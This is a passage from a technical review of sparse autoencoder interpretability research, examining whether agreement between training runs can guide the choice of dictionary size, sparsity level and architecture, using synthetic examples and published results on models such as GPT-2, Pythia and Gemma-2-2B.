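A latent's contribution to reconstruction, measured only when it fires, predicted stability almost as well, at 0.80. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' masking test. All six statistics together reached 0.87, and a classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. Researchers could therefore estimate, without training several SAEs, which latents will recur, but the estimate wouldn't show whether those latents are meaningful.

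### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important latents were less stable than the dictionary as a whole in five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. Only 5–11% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. If stable latents contributed most to the predictions, the top 50 should have been among the most stable.

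The cause was a single direction that accounted for over 90% of the variation in these models' activations. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few token positions. Suppose this direction is (1, 0, 0). One SAE may reconstruct it by adding the latents (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at strength 1, so that their second components cancel. Another may use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both reconstructions are exact, but a latent from one SAE has a cosine of only 0.25 with a latent from the other.

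Removing one of these latents does a lot of damage because its partner's sideways part no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models by removing only the sideways part, which caused 88–100% of the harm. TopK training does not favor a single latent along (1, 0, 0), although that latent would need a total strength of 1 instead of 2. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on total strength in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%.

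They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In every model that had shown the problem, at least 73% of the top 50 latents then had matches. The ten most important latents now recurred 1.4 to 2 times as often as latents in the dictionary overall.

So low stability had correctly identified latents that were misranked by importance. On Pythia-1.4B, intervening on latents from the original top 50 never produced the intended change in subject–verb agreement. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, the interventions worked 32% of the time. But the dominant direction is real, and the models use it. A stability filter would delete the latents that represent it, and five of the ten dictionaries they examined had no single latent that could replace them.

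It is unclear why Gerasimov and colleagues missed these latents in their masking test on GPT-2. The latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample contains few of them, and the two studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and training text. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 between importance and reproducibility, which is much weaker than a comparison of the most and least stable latents suggests.

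### Matching directions with different effects

Most of these results count a latent as recurring if another run has a latent with a similar decoder direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested what such a match can miss by comparing latents with the known features of a small synthetic model, rather than with latents from other seeds. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features that the model represented had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. For two of them, the matched latent never fired when the feature was present, despite a cosine above 0.999. Bal calls such matches causally inert, since removing a latent that isn't firing has no effect.

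Both cases arose because the model had stored two features in opposite directions and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. That latent fired for only one of the features, but the score ignored signs and counted it as a match for both. In a poorly trained SAE, 3 of 18 matched features had inert latents. (The abstract's figure of 77% refers to 17 of 22 pairs in an earlier run, and Bal describes only one of them as passing the 0.90 cut-off.) A test on GPT-2 found one inert match among seven, too few to estimate a rate.

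PW-MCC also ignores signs, so it has the same weakness. Even latents that match with the right sign can have different effects on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li removed a latent from an image model, recorded how the output changed, and did the same with its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary.

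Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient for a pair to pass in these three settings. Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both its encoder and its decoder directions, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this standard (41%) failed, compared with 11% at layer 11. The failure rate may be higher at layer 6 partly because the SAEs there had about 550 active latents per image patch, compared with 76 at layer 11.

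Li also selected the latents that passed with all four other seeds. In nine of the ten SAEs from DINOv2 layer 6 and SigLIP, these latents reconstructed more of the activations than any of 200 random sets of the same size. This supports the masking result from GPT-2, using a stricter definition of recurrence and a different kind of model.

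## Can stability choose the dictionary size?

In a given SAE, the latents that recur across runs seem to be more useful on average than those that don't. Choosing a dictionary size by stability, however, means comparing the average agreement of whole dictionaries with different numbers of latents. Paulo and Belrose found that this agreement fell as they added latents to SAEs on Pythia-160M. They also report that 42% of latents were shared at a dictionary size of 32,768 and 30% at 131,000, but these figures come from different language models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of size alone.

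EleutherAI, their research group, reported 53% for SAEs with 32,768 latents in an earlier post on the same work, so the exact level is uncertain, but the trend was the same. EleutherAI also tried a looser rule, which counts a latent as shared whenever the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner, however dissimilar the two latents are. Even under that rule, more than 30% of latents differed between runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents.

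If this trend held everywhere, choosing the most stable dictionary would always mean choosing the smallest candidate, and adding smaller candidates would reduce the chosen size further.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they tested three layers in each of three models. The table shows four of these nine cases, in per cent, with stable and unstable defined as before.

| Model and layer | Stable at 16,384 latents | at 32,768 | at 65,536 | Unstable at 16,384 latents | at 32,768 | at 65,536 |
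|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 22 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51 | 57 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68 | 63 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |

Choosing the size with the most stable latents would select 16,384 in five of the nine cases, 32,768 in two and 65,536 in two. Choosing the size with the fewest unstable latents would give a different answer in five of the nine. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the first rule selects the smallest dictionary and the second selects the largest. The differences there are only a few percentage points, which is probably too small to justify a choice, since the main experiment at that layer gave 52% stable and 10% unstable latents for the same size.

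The jump to 47% unstable in Pythia is too large to dismiss this way. Dead latents may be one cause, because their directions may stay close to their random starting values.

It's hard to say why the two studies found different trends. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion for a match, and Gerasimov and colleagues used less training data and a different part of the network.

### Mismatched sizes with known features

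Synthetic data can show what happens to stability when a dictionary has too many or too few latents. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE exactly as many latents as there were true features, GT-MCC and PW-MCC both reached about 0.97. They then tried two mismatches, with eight features active at a time:

| True features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
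| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

They call the first case the redundant regime. The SAE found nearly every true feature, but several latents matched the same feature about equally well, and different runs produced different sets of latents. In a similar experiment with 40 true features and 160 latents, well over 40 latents were highly similar to a true feature.

The two scores differ partly because PW-MCC includes the 80 spare latents and GT-MCC ignores them. If the 80 best latents agreed across runs at 0.90, an average of 0.64 among the spare ones would bring PW-MCC down to 0.77. A researcher who relied on stability could therefore reject a dictionary that contained almost everything of interest.

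In the second case, the compressive regime, the SAE had room for only a tenth of the features, and both scores fell. Recovery was worse than the score of 0.75 suggests, because random directions can also score high. A nearly identical experiment with 20-dimensional activations gave a GT-MCC of 0.74 and a PW-MCC of 0.62. By a rough calculation, 80 random directions in 20 dimensions would have a GT-MCC of about 0.67 against 800 random features, and two such random sets would have a PW-MCC of about 0.5.

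Song and colleagues also varied this experiment by dividing the 800 features into groups, so that only features from the same group occurred together. With 100 groups, PW-MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. So stability can improve without better recovery, even when the dictionary size stays the same.

These results suggest that stability is highest when the dictionary has the right size, but they come from different datasets. A set of 800 features is more crowded than a set of 80, which could reduce agreement at any dictionary size. A proper test would vary only the number of latents.

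In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 20 SAEs with 256 latents and 20 with 512 on the same data, which had 256 true features in 64 dimensions. Half of the features belonged to pairs in which one never occurred without the other. With 256 latents, the correct size, 0.1% of true features had their own latent at a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. With 512 latents, 3.6% did, and the median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent rose from 0.57 to 0.71.

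The larger dictionary was better, but neither was good, because both used far too many latents to reconstruct the data almost perfectly. Each input had about 6 active true features, but activated about 78 latents in the smaller SAEs and 120 in the larger ones. Plascencia compared the runs by summary scores and did not match their latents, so we can't tell which size would have had the higher PW-MCC.

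The correct size also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs that had the true number of features (3,200) and the true number active at once (20). BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. If training fails this badly even at the right size, there is little reason to expect stability to identify that size.

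### Small dictionaries blend features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents and the features are correlated, it mixes part of a missing feature into the latents it has, rather than representing some features correctly and leaving out the rest. They call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error, which is lower when a latent captures a little of the missing feature along with its own.

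One of their examples has a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without it. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The features are perpendicular and always have strength 1. If the SAE has one latent and uses the same direction to encode and decode, the lowest squared error comes from the main eigenvector of

$$M = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

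The best direction is about (0.96, 0.29), mostly the parent with some of the child mixed in. If the parent instead occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the best direction becomes about (0.76, 0.65).

Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found a single minimum, which a sparsity penalty did not move. Every run that reaches this minimum will learn the same blend, so PW-MCC will be 1. When the features were correlated but neither depended on the other, adding a second latent recovered both exactly.

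They also looked for hedging in real models. They trained an SAE, added 64 new latents, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, the new latents should draw those parts out. As controls, they subtracted the movement along random directions and trained a copy without extra latents. In one example on Gemma-2-2B, a new latent for CSS style sheets drew out part of an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets.

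On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined as the dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

Chanin and colleagues did not test whether the same blends recur across seeds in language models. The correlations that cause the blends are in the data, so the blends probably don't depend much on the starting weights. Which features get a latent may still vary between runs. In Song and colleagues' compressive experiment, all 800 features were equally common, so nothing favored the same 80 in every run. If a few features were much more common than the rest, the same ones would probably get latents in every run, with the same others blended in, and a small dictionary could then be very stable and still wrong.

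### Large dictionaries split and absorb

Adding latents reduces hedging but worsens feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, a latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for US cities may fail to fire on New York and Detroit because each has its own latent. The specific latent's direction then also contains the general "US city" direction. The earlier example, in which one latent represented both "dog" and "animal" because this lowered the sparsity penalty, is also a case of absorption.

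In that example, the only best solution involved absorption, so every run that found it would repeat the error. With fewer latents, which specific concepts get one can be arbitrary. EleutherAI conjectured in a post that this explains part of the disagreement between seeds, since different runs may learn different patterns of absorption if several give similar losses.

Paulo and Belrose later doubted that absorption was the main cause of disagreement between runs. Absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, but both changes made their SAEs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was not designed for the part of the network they studied. Their argument does not rule out absorption that is common and the same in every run, which would be worse for a stability test.

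Evidence on splitting depends on what counts as a split. Plascencia counted a feature as split if at least two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with it. This happened in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents and in none of the runs with 256, so these near-duplicates did not appear consistently. Splits that follow real subcategories, such as letters and digits in base64 text, should be more repeatable because the subcategories are in the data.

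A small example shows how these errors could affect stability when only the dictionary size changes. Suppose every input contains a parent feature, which occurs alone on half of the inputs and with one of ten equally common child features on the other half. All 11 features are perpendicular and have strength 1. Only one latent can fire at a time, there are no biases, and training always finds a solution with the lowest error.

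| Latents | What the SAE learns | PW-MCC | GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent, with a little of every child | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | The parent with a little of seven children, and three latents that each combine the parent with one child | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 11 | The parent, and ten latents that each combine the parent with one child | 1 | 0.73 |

With four latents, there are 120 equally good ways to choose the three children, and two runs share only 0.9 of the three on average. With one or 11 latents, there is no arbitrary choice, so these sizes are the most stable. Taking the largest stable size, as Ben-Hur and colleagues did for clusters, would select 11. That is the true number of features, but ten of the 11 latents are 45 degrees away from the features they should represent.

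GT-MCC would also be a poor guide to dictionary size, even if we could measure it on real models. It is highest for the dictionary with a single latent, because it does not penalise leaving out the other ten features.

### Is there a right size?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* challenges the assumption we have made so far, that some number of latents is correct. It defines canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler parts), and argues that SAEs do not find such a set at any size. A stability test at a fixed size addresses only uniqueness.

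The evidence against completeness comes from stitching, a method that moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE are called novel latents. Adding one usually improves reconstruction, which suggests that the smaller SAE was missing something. Reconstruction latents do have a close counterpart, and adding one usually makes reconstruction worse because the same information then counts twice, so it has to replace its counterpart.

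In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did much worse than usual on text where that latent fired.

By contrast, two SAEs of the same size shared 94% of their latents at the same cosine cut-off of 0.7. The latents were therefore fairly repeatable within each size but differed between sizes. These SAEs used an L1 penalty, which generally gives more agreement than TopK, so a selection rule also had little instability to use.

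To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke 49,152 latents into combinations of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only the meta-latents' descriptions, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

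This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs share simpler parts, but it's weaker evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Absorption could also produce a similar result, because a latent for Einstein that had absorbed "scientist" and "German" would contain those directions as well as one of its own. In the example with ten children, the general part makes up half of each child latent's squared length.

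The paper concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, but leaves open whether canonical units exist that another method could find. Its experiments covered only two language models and dictionaries of at most 98,304 latents.

Even if a model has a definite number of features, that number may be far larger than any practical dictionary size. *SynthSAEBench* recommends using 4,096 latents for its 16,384 true features because SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. It estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models had close to that many, even an SAE with 16 million latents would have room for fewer than 2% of them. Choosing a size would then mean deciding which features to leave out, and no candidate size would be correct.

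*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* therefore recommends trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Someone looking for individual chemical elements may need a large SAE, while someone who wants one latent for mathematical text may do better with a small one. The paper's tests support this. The effect of size on classifying text with a single latent varied across eight datasets. Larger SAEs generally did worse in another test, which measured how well removing the latents for one concept left other concepts unaffected.

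This advice is sensible when the task has known answers. It is less helpful for someone searching a model for concepts nobody has thought of, because they have no score for comparing dictionary sizes. Stability is also most tempting in that case, since it needs no labels.

Researchers can avoid settling on one dictionary size by using a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries provide both coarse and fine descriptions. Chanin and colleagues trained some on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The nesting encourages general concepts to appear in the smaller dictionaries and discourages absorption.

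But the inner levels are small dictionaries, so they suffer from hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by weighting the levels differently in the loss. Giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. In a small synthetic example, one weight almost removed both errors when all child features were equally common, but no single weight worked for all of them when their frequencies differed. Researchers who use this design still have to choose both the size and the weight of every level.

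## Can stability choose the sparsity?

Song and colleagues propose choosing the $k$ with the highest PW-MCC. This works only if agreement between runs falls on both sides of the right $k$. They argue that when $k$ is too large, many combinations of latents reconstruct an activation about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. When $k$ is too small, they expect runs to represent concepts inconsistently. The rule depends on this second claim, because if agreement kept rising as $k$ fell, the smallest $k$ tried would always have the highest PW-MCC.

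### The evidence for a peak

To test the effect of a wrong $k$, Song and colleagues generated data from 40 true features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 40 latents at even values of $k$ from 2 to 16, five times each. Recovery peaked at $k=8$, the true number, and fell faster below it than above it.

However, they plotted GT-MCC, not PW-MCC. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the right $k$ gives the best dictionary, but it doesn't show that runs agree most at that $k$. To link the two scores, they rely on their other synthetic experiments, in which PW-MCC and GT-MCC rose together. But $k$ equalled the true number of active features in all of those experiments, so they can't show whether the scores still rise together when $k$ is wrong.

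The data also had only 8 dimensions, too few for the uniqueness theorem behind their argument to apply. The theorem requires any $2k$ latents to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 8 dimensions when $k$ is above 4, and the true $k$ was 8. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 40 directions in 8 dimensions would match at about 0.7, which leaves little room between chance and a perfect score.

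Song and colleagues acknowledge that a high PW-MCC combined with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low and the runs learn the same incomplete set of features. They also advise setting $k$ at 1.2 to 1.5 times the likely true value when in doubt, because recovery suffers less when $k$ is too high than when it is too low. Both points are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with choosing the $k$ that has the highest PW-MCC.

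On language models, they tried $k$ = 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. For Pythia-160M, TopK was most stable at $k=20$, with a PW-MCC of 0.82. Since $k=20$ was the smallest value they tried, a smaller $k$ might have scored even higher. Of the seven architectures they tested on Pythia, five were most stable at the sparsest setting available and the other two at the second sparsest.

The result was different on Gemma-2-2B, where the best TopK setting was $k=80$, with a PW-MCC of 0.79, and six of the seven architectures scored highest at an intermediate setting. This is the best evidence that stability can peak on real activations. But the Gemma experiments used only two seeds, so each score comes from a single pair of runs, which isn't enough to show that 80 is reliably more stable than 40 or 160.

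### Agreement usually falls as more latents fire

Gerasimov and colleagues varied sparsity at layer 7 of GPT-2 while keeping the dictionary at 16,384 latents. The table shows their results for three architectures, with stable and unstable defined as before.

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
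| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

For TopK, choosing by reconstruction would give $k=80$ and choosing by stability would give $k=32$. These are the two ends of the range, so neither result establishes a best value. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 reduces the number of stable latents by about 2,000. For JumpReLU, stability barely changes with L0, and the choice depends on whether the goal is to have as many stable latents as possible or as few unstable ones as possible.

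Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stricter limit on how many latents may fire leaves an SAE with fewer equally good ways to describe the same activations. With the three colour arrows, for example, runs can end up with different angles if two latents may fire, but if only one may fire, each arrow has to point at the data.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that 64% of latents on Pythia-70M were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. More training didn't help at $k=256$.

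Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so $k=256$ is an extreme setting that allows half as many active latents as dimensions. Most of the latents were dead at this setting, compared with 0.2% at $k=64$ and 1.4% at $k=128$. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, but a researcher could have rejected this SAE by counting them, without training SAEs with other seeds.

Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend with a stricter definition of a shared latent and a different part of Pythia-160M, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on one way of measuring stability.

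Low agreement at a large $k$ is a reasonable warning that the SAE has too much freedom, but using stability to choose $k$ is harder. For clustering, Ben-Hur and colleagues choose the largest setting that is still stable, which requires a point at which stability breaks down. In the TopK results on GPT-2, stability declines smoothly, so their rule would need an arbitrary cut-off. Choosing the most stable setting instead usually means choosing the smallest $k$, which is safe only if a small $k$ does little harm.

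### What happens when too few latents can fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a small $k$ does a lot of harm. Their simplest synthetic model has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

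They then lowered the L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so any errors had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0, but none of one another. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of feature 0. Without correlation, the latents did not mix.

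Mixing helps because an active latent carries information about features that the limit leaves out. If feature 0 is more likely than usual when feature 1 is present, adding a little of feature 0 to the latent for feature 1 improves the reconstruction on average. Hedging in small dictionaries works the same way, except that here the SAE has enough latents but can't activate enough of them at once.

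Negative correlations could make this problem widespread in language, where most pairs of concepts have little to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component for the concept of Harry Potter.

In their larger model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were particularly bad. The SAE with an L0 of 5 is the one that had a lower reconstruction error than the true dictionary in the comparison near the beginning.

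The damage was also hard to reverse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

The right L0 also depends on the dictionary size. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the best dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that were active. Even these dictionaries contained some hedging. Researchers therefore can't choose one sparsity and reuse it for every dictionary size.

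### Why training moves away from the true dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when $k$ is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. They assumed perpendicular features of length 1, one latent per feature, no biases, and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder.

Take the true dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

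$$l_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{f_i+\varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Now consider an input that contains both features, at strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, where latent $i$ fires but the limit excludes latent $j$. The squared error from these two features is

$$E(\varepsilon)=\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

Without a tilt, the error is $m_j^2$, because the SAE misses feature $j$ entirely. The slope at that point is $-2m_im_j$, so a small tilt reduces the error.

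The tilt increases the error on other inputs, but only slightly. With both strengths at 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the error on the input above falls from 1 to 0.80. The error rises from 0 to 0.01 when latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent, and from 0 to 0.02 when both latents fire. For small tilts, the decrease is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the increases are proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. So no matter how rarely the limit excludes feature $j$, a small enough tilt reduces the average error.

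The theorem applies whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ active features. This can happen with a TopK SAE even if $k$ equals the true average, since some inputs usually contain more features than average. BatchTopK is less affected because it can give those inputs more latents. This is another reason to set $k$ somewhat high rather than low.

But the proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Because $m_i$ and $m_j$ are both positive, it predicts that a latent will take on a positive amount of the missing feature regardless of the correlation. In the experiments, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when there was no correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the argument also covers negative mixing, but the derivation doesn't show this. The difference may come from biases, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature,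 so the latents only have to account for deviations from that average, and these depend on the correlation.

### Looking for mixtures inside one dictionary

If many latents contain some of the same feature, they will point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose choosing L0 with the help of a measure of similarity within a single dictionary. For a dictionary with $h$ latents $a_1,\dots,a_h$, it is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

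$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|$$

Suppose two latents stand for perpendicular features, but each also contains some of a third feature and has a cosine of 0.3 with it. The cosine between the two latents is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For comparison, random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017.

In the model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This was still roughly true when the features had to share only 40 dimensions and so overlapped. The method requires SAEs at several values of L0 but, unlike a stability test, doesn't require several seeds at each.

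They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As an independent check, they used more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers performed best at about the same L0.

They estimate that the right L0 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is between 200 and 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that SAEs in common use have too few active latents. They tested only a few layers of two models, and other models may need different values.

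The best L0 is also uncertain. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest value did not coincide with the best probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead used the "elbow", the point just before the sharp rise. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent. They say $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one.

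A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary either. PCA always returns perpendicular directions, so it scores zero even in the earlier example where the true features had a cosine of 0.6. The measure is most useful when the true features are nearly perpendicular, and nobody knows how often that holds in language models.

### Two rules at the same layer

Song and colleagues also used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so we can compare the two ways of choosing sparsity. Choosing by PW-MCC gave $k=80$ for both TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, although the sweep included 160 and 320. The combination of $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing pointed to 200 or more. The stability experiment used a larger dictionary, with 65,536 latents, but this doesn't explain the lower choice because larger dictionaries should need a higher L0.

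If the correct L0 is 200, choosing by stability gives an SAE only 40% of the active latents it needs. In the model with 50 features, every latent was a mixture when L0 was 5, which is 45% of the true value. The correlations between Gemma's features are unknown, so the damage there may be less severe. But the concern applies to a sweep that researchers actually ran.

The comparison doesn't prove that the SAEs at $k=80$ agreed on mixtures. They might have agreed because they found many correct latents, with mixing confined to the other latents. To tell which happened, we need to know whether mixtures recur across runs.

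### Would every run learn the same mixtures?

The theorem shows that training will move away from the true dictionary, but not where it will end up. A small example shows that both outcomes are possible. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), always at strength 1, and let the SAE have two latents. As in the theorem, the SAE has no biases and uses the same directions to encode and decode.

With $k=1$, the SAE has to cover three kinds of input (either feature alone, or both together) with two latents that can't fire at the same time. This is essentially a clustering problem. The table shows the best dictionary for two sets of frequencies. In both sets, 20% of inputs contain neither feature.

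| First alone, second alone, both | $k$ | Best dictionary | Error | PW-MCC | GT-MCC | $c_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 20% | 1 | (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85) | 0.08 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 30%, 30%, 20% | 1 | (1, 0) and (0.45, 0.89), or (0.89, 0.45) and (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Either of the above | 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $k=1$, the true dictionary has an error of 0.20 in both cases, so a mixture is always better. When the second feature appears alone less often, the best solution mixes some of the first feature into the second feature's latent. Every run that finds this solution makes the same mistake. PW-MCC is 1 at both values of $k$, so we can't use it to tell which $k$ is right.

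When the features are equally common, either latent can become the mixture, and two runs disagree half the time. This resembles k-means with two equal intervals. PW-MCC is higher for $k=2$, the correct choice, but only by 0.05. A test with the usual cut-off of 0.7 would not detect the difference, because every latent has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.89 even when the runs disagree.

In this example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ gives the right $k$ for both sets of frequencies, but the example favors it because the true features are exactly perpendicular.

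Real SAEs have thousands of latents, and theory doesn't settle which case is more typical. The correlations that cause mixing come from the data, which should push the latents toward similar mixtures in every run. But training with a low L0 can get stuck in a poor solution, as the experiment that raised L0 from 2 to 11 suggests. If there are many such solutions, runs may end with different mixtures, and low stability would then correctly indicate that $k$ is too small.

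Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds at each L0 in the model with 50 features and three in the language models. They reported how much the scores varied across seeds, but not how well the latents matched. Similar values of $c_{\text{dec}}$ don't show that the latents match, because rotating a whole dictionary leaves $c_{\text{dec}}$ unchanged but destroys the dictionary's match with other runs.

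The sparsity experiment by Song and colleagues can't fill this gap either. They chose the active features at random for each input, so the data lacked the correlations that make consistent mixing likely. In their experiment with grouped features, PW-MCC rose but recovery did not improve. This hints that shared correlations can make runs agree on wrong features, but that experiment used the correct $k$ and a dictionary that was too small.

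*SynthSAEBench* would be a good place to run the missing test. Its features are correlated, many belong to hierarchies, and 34 are active on average. The benchmark's experiments already include SAEs with L0 from 15 to 45 and five seeds at each value. Researchers could match the five dictionaries with one another as well as with the true features. If PW-MCC and GT-MCC peaked at about the same L0, stability would be a useful guide to sparsity on this kind of data. If PW-MCC kept rising as L0 fell towards 15 while GT-MCC dropped, choosing by stability would select the wrong dictionaries.

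## Can stability choose the architecture?

Researchers also use agreement between runs to compare SAE architectures. Published rankings contradict each other about which architecture is most stable, and we need to settle that before asking whether the most stable one is the best.

Song and colleagues compared seven architectures on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent across seeds, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK, and the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty came last at 0.47. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs far more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At nearly the same L0, 81% of the ReLU latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK.

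### Why the rankings disagree

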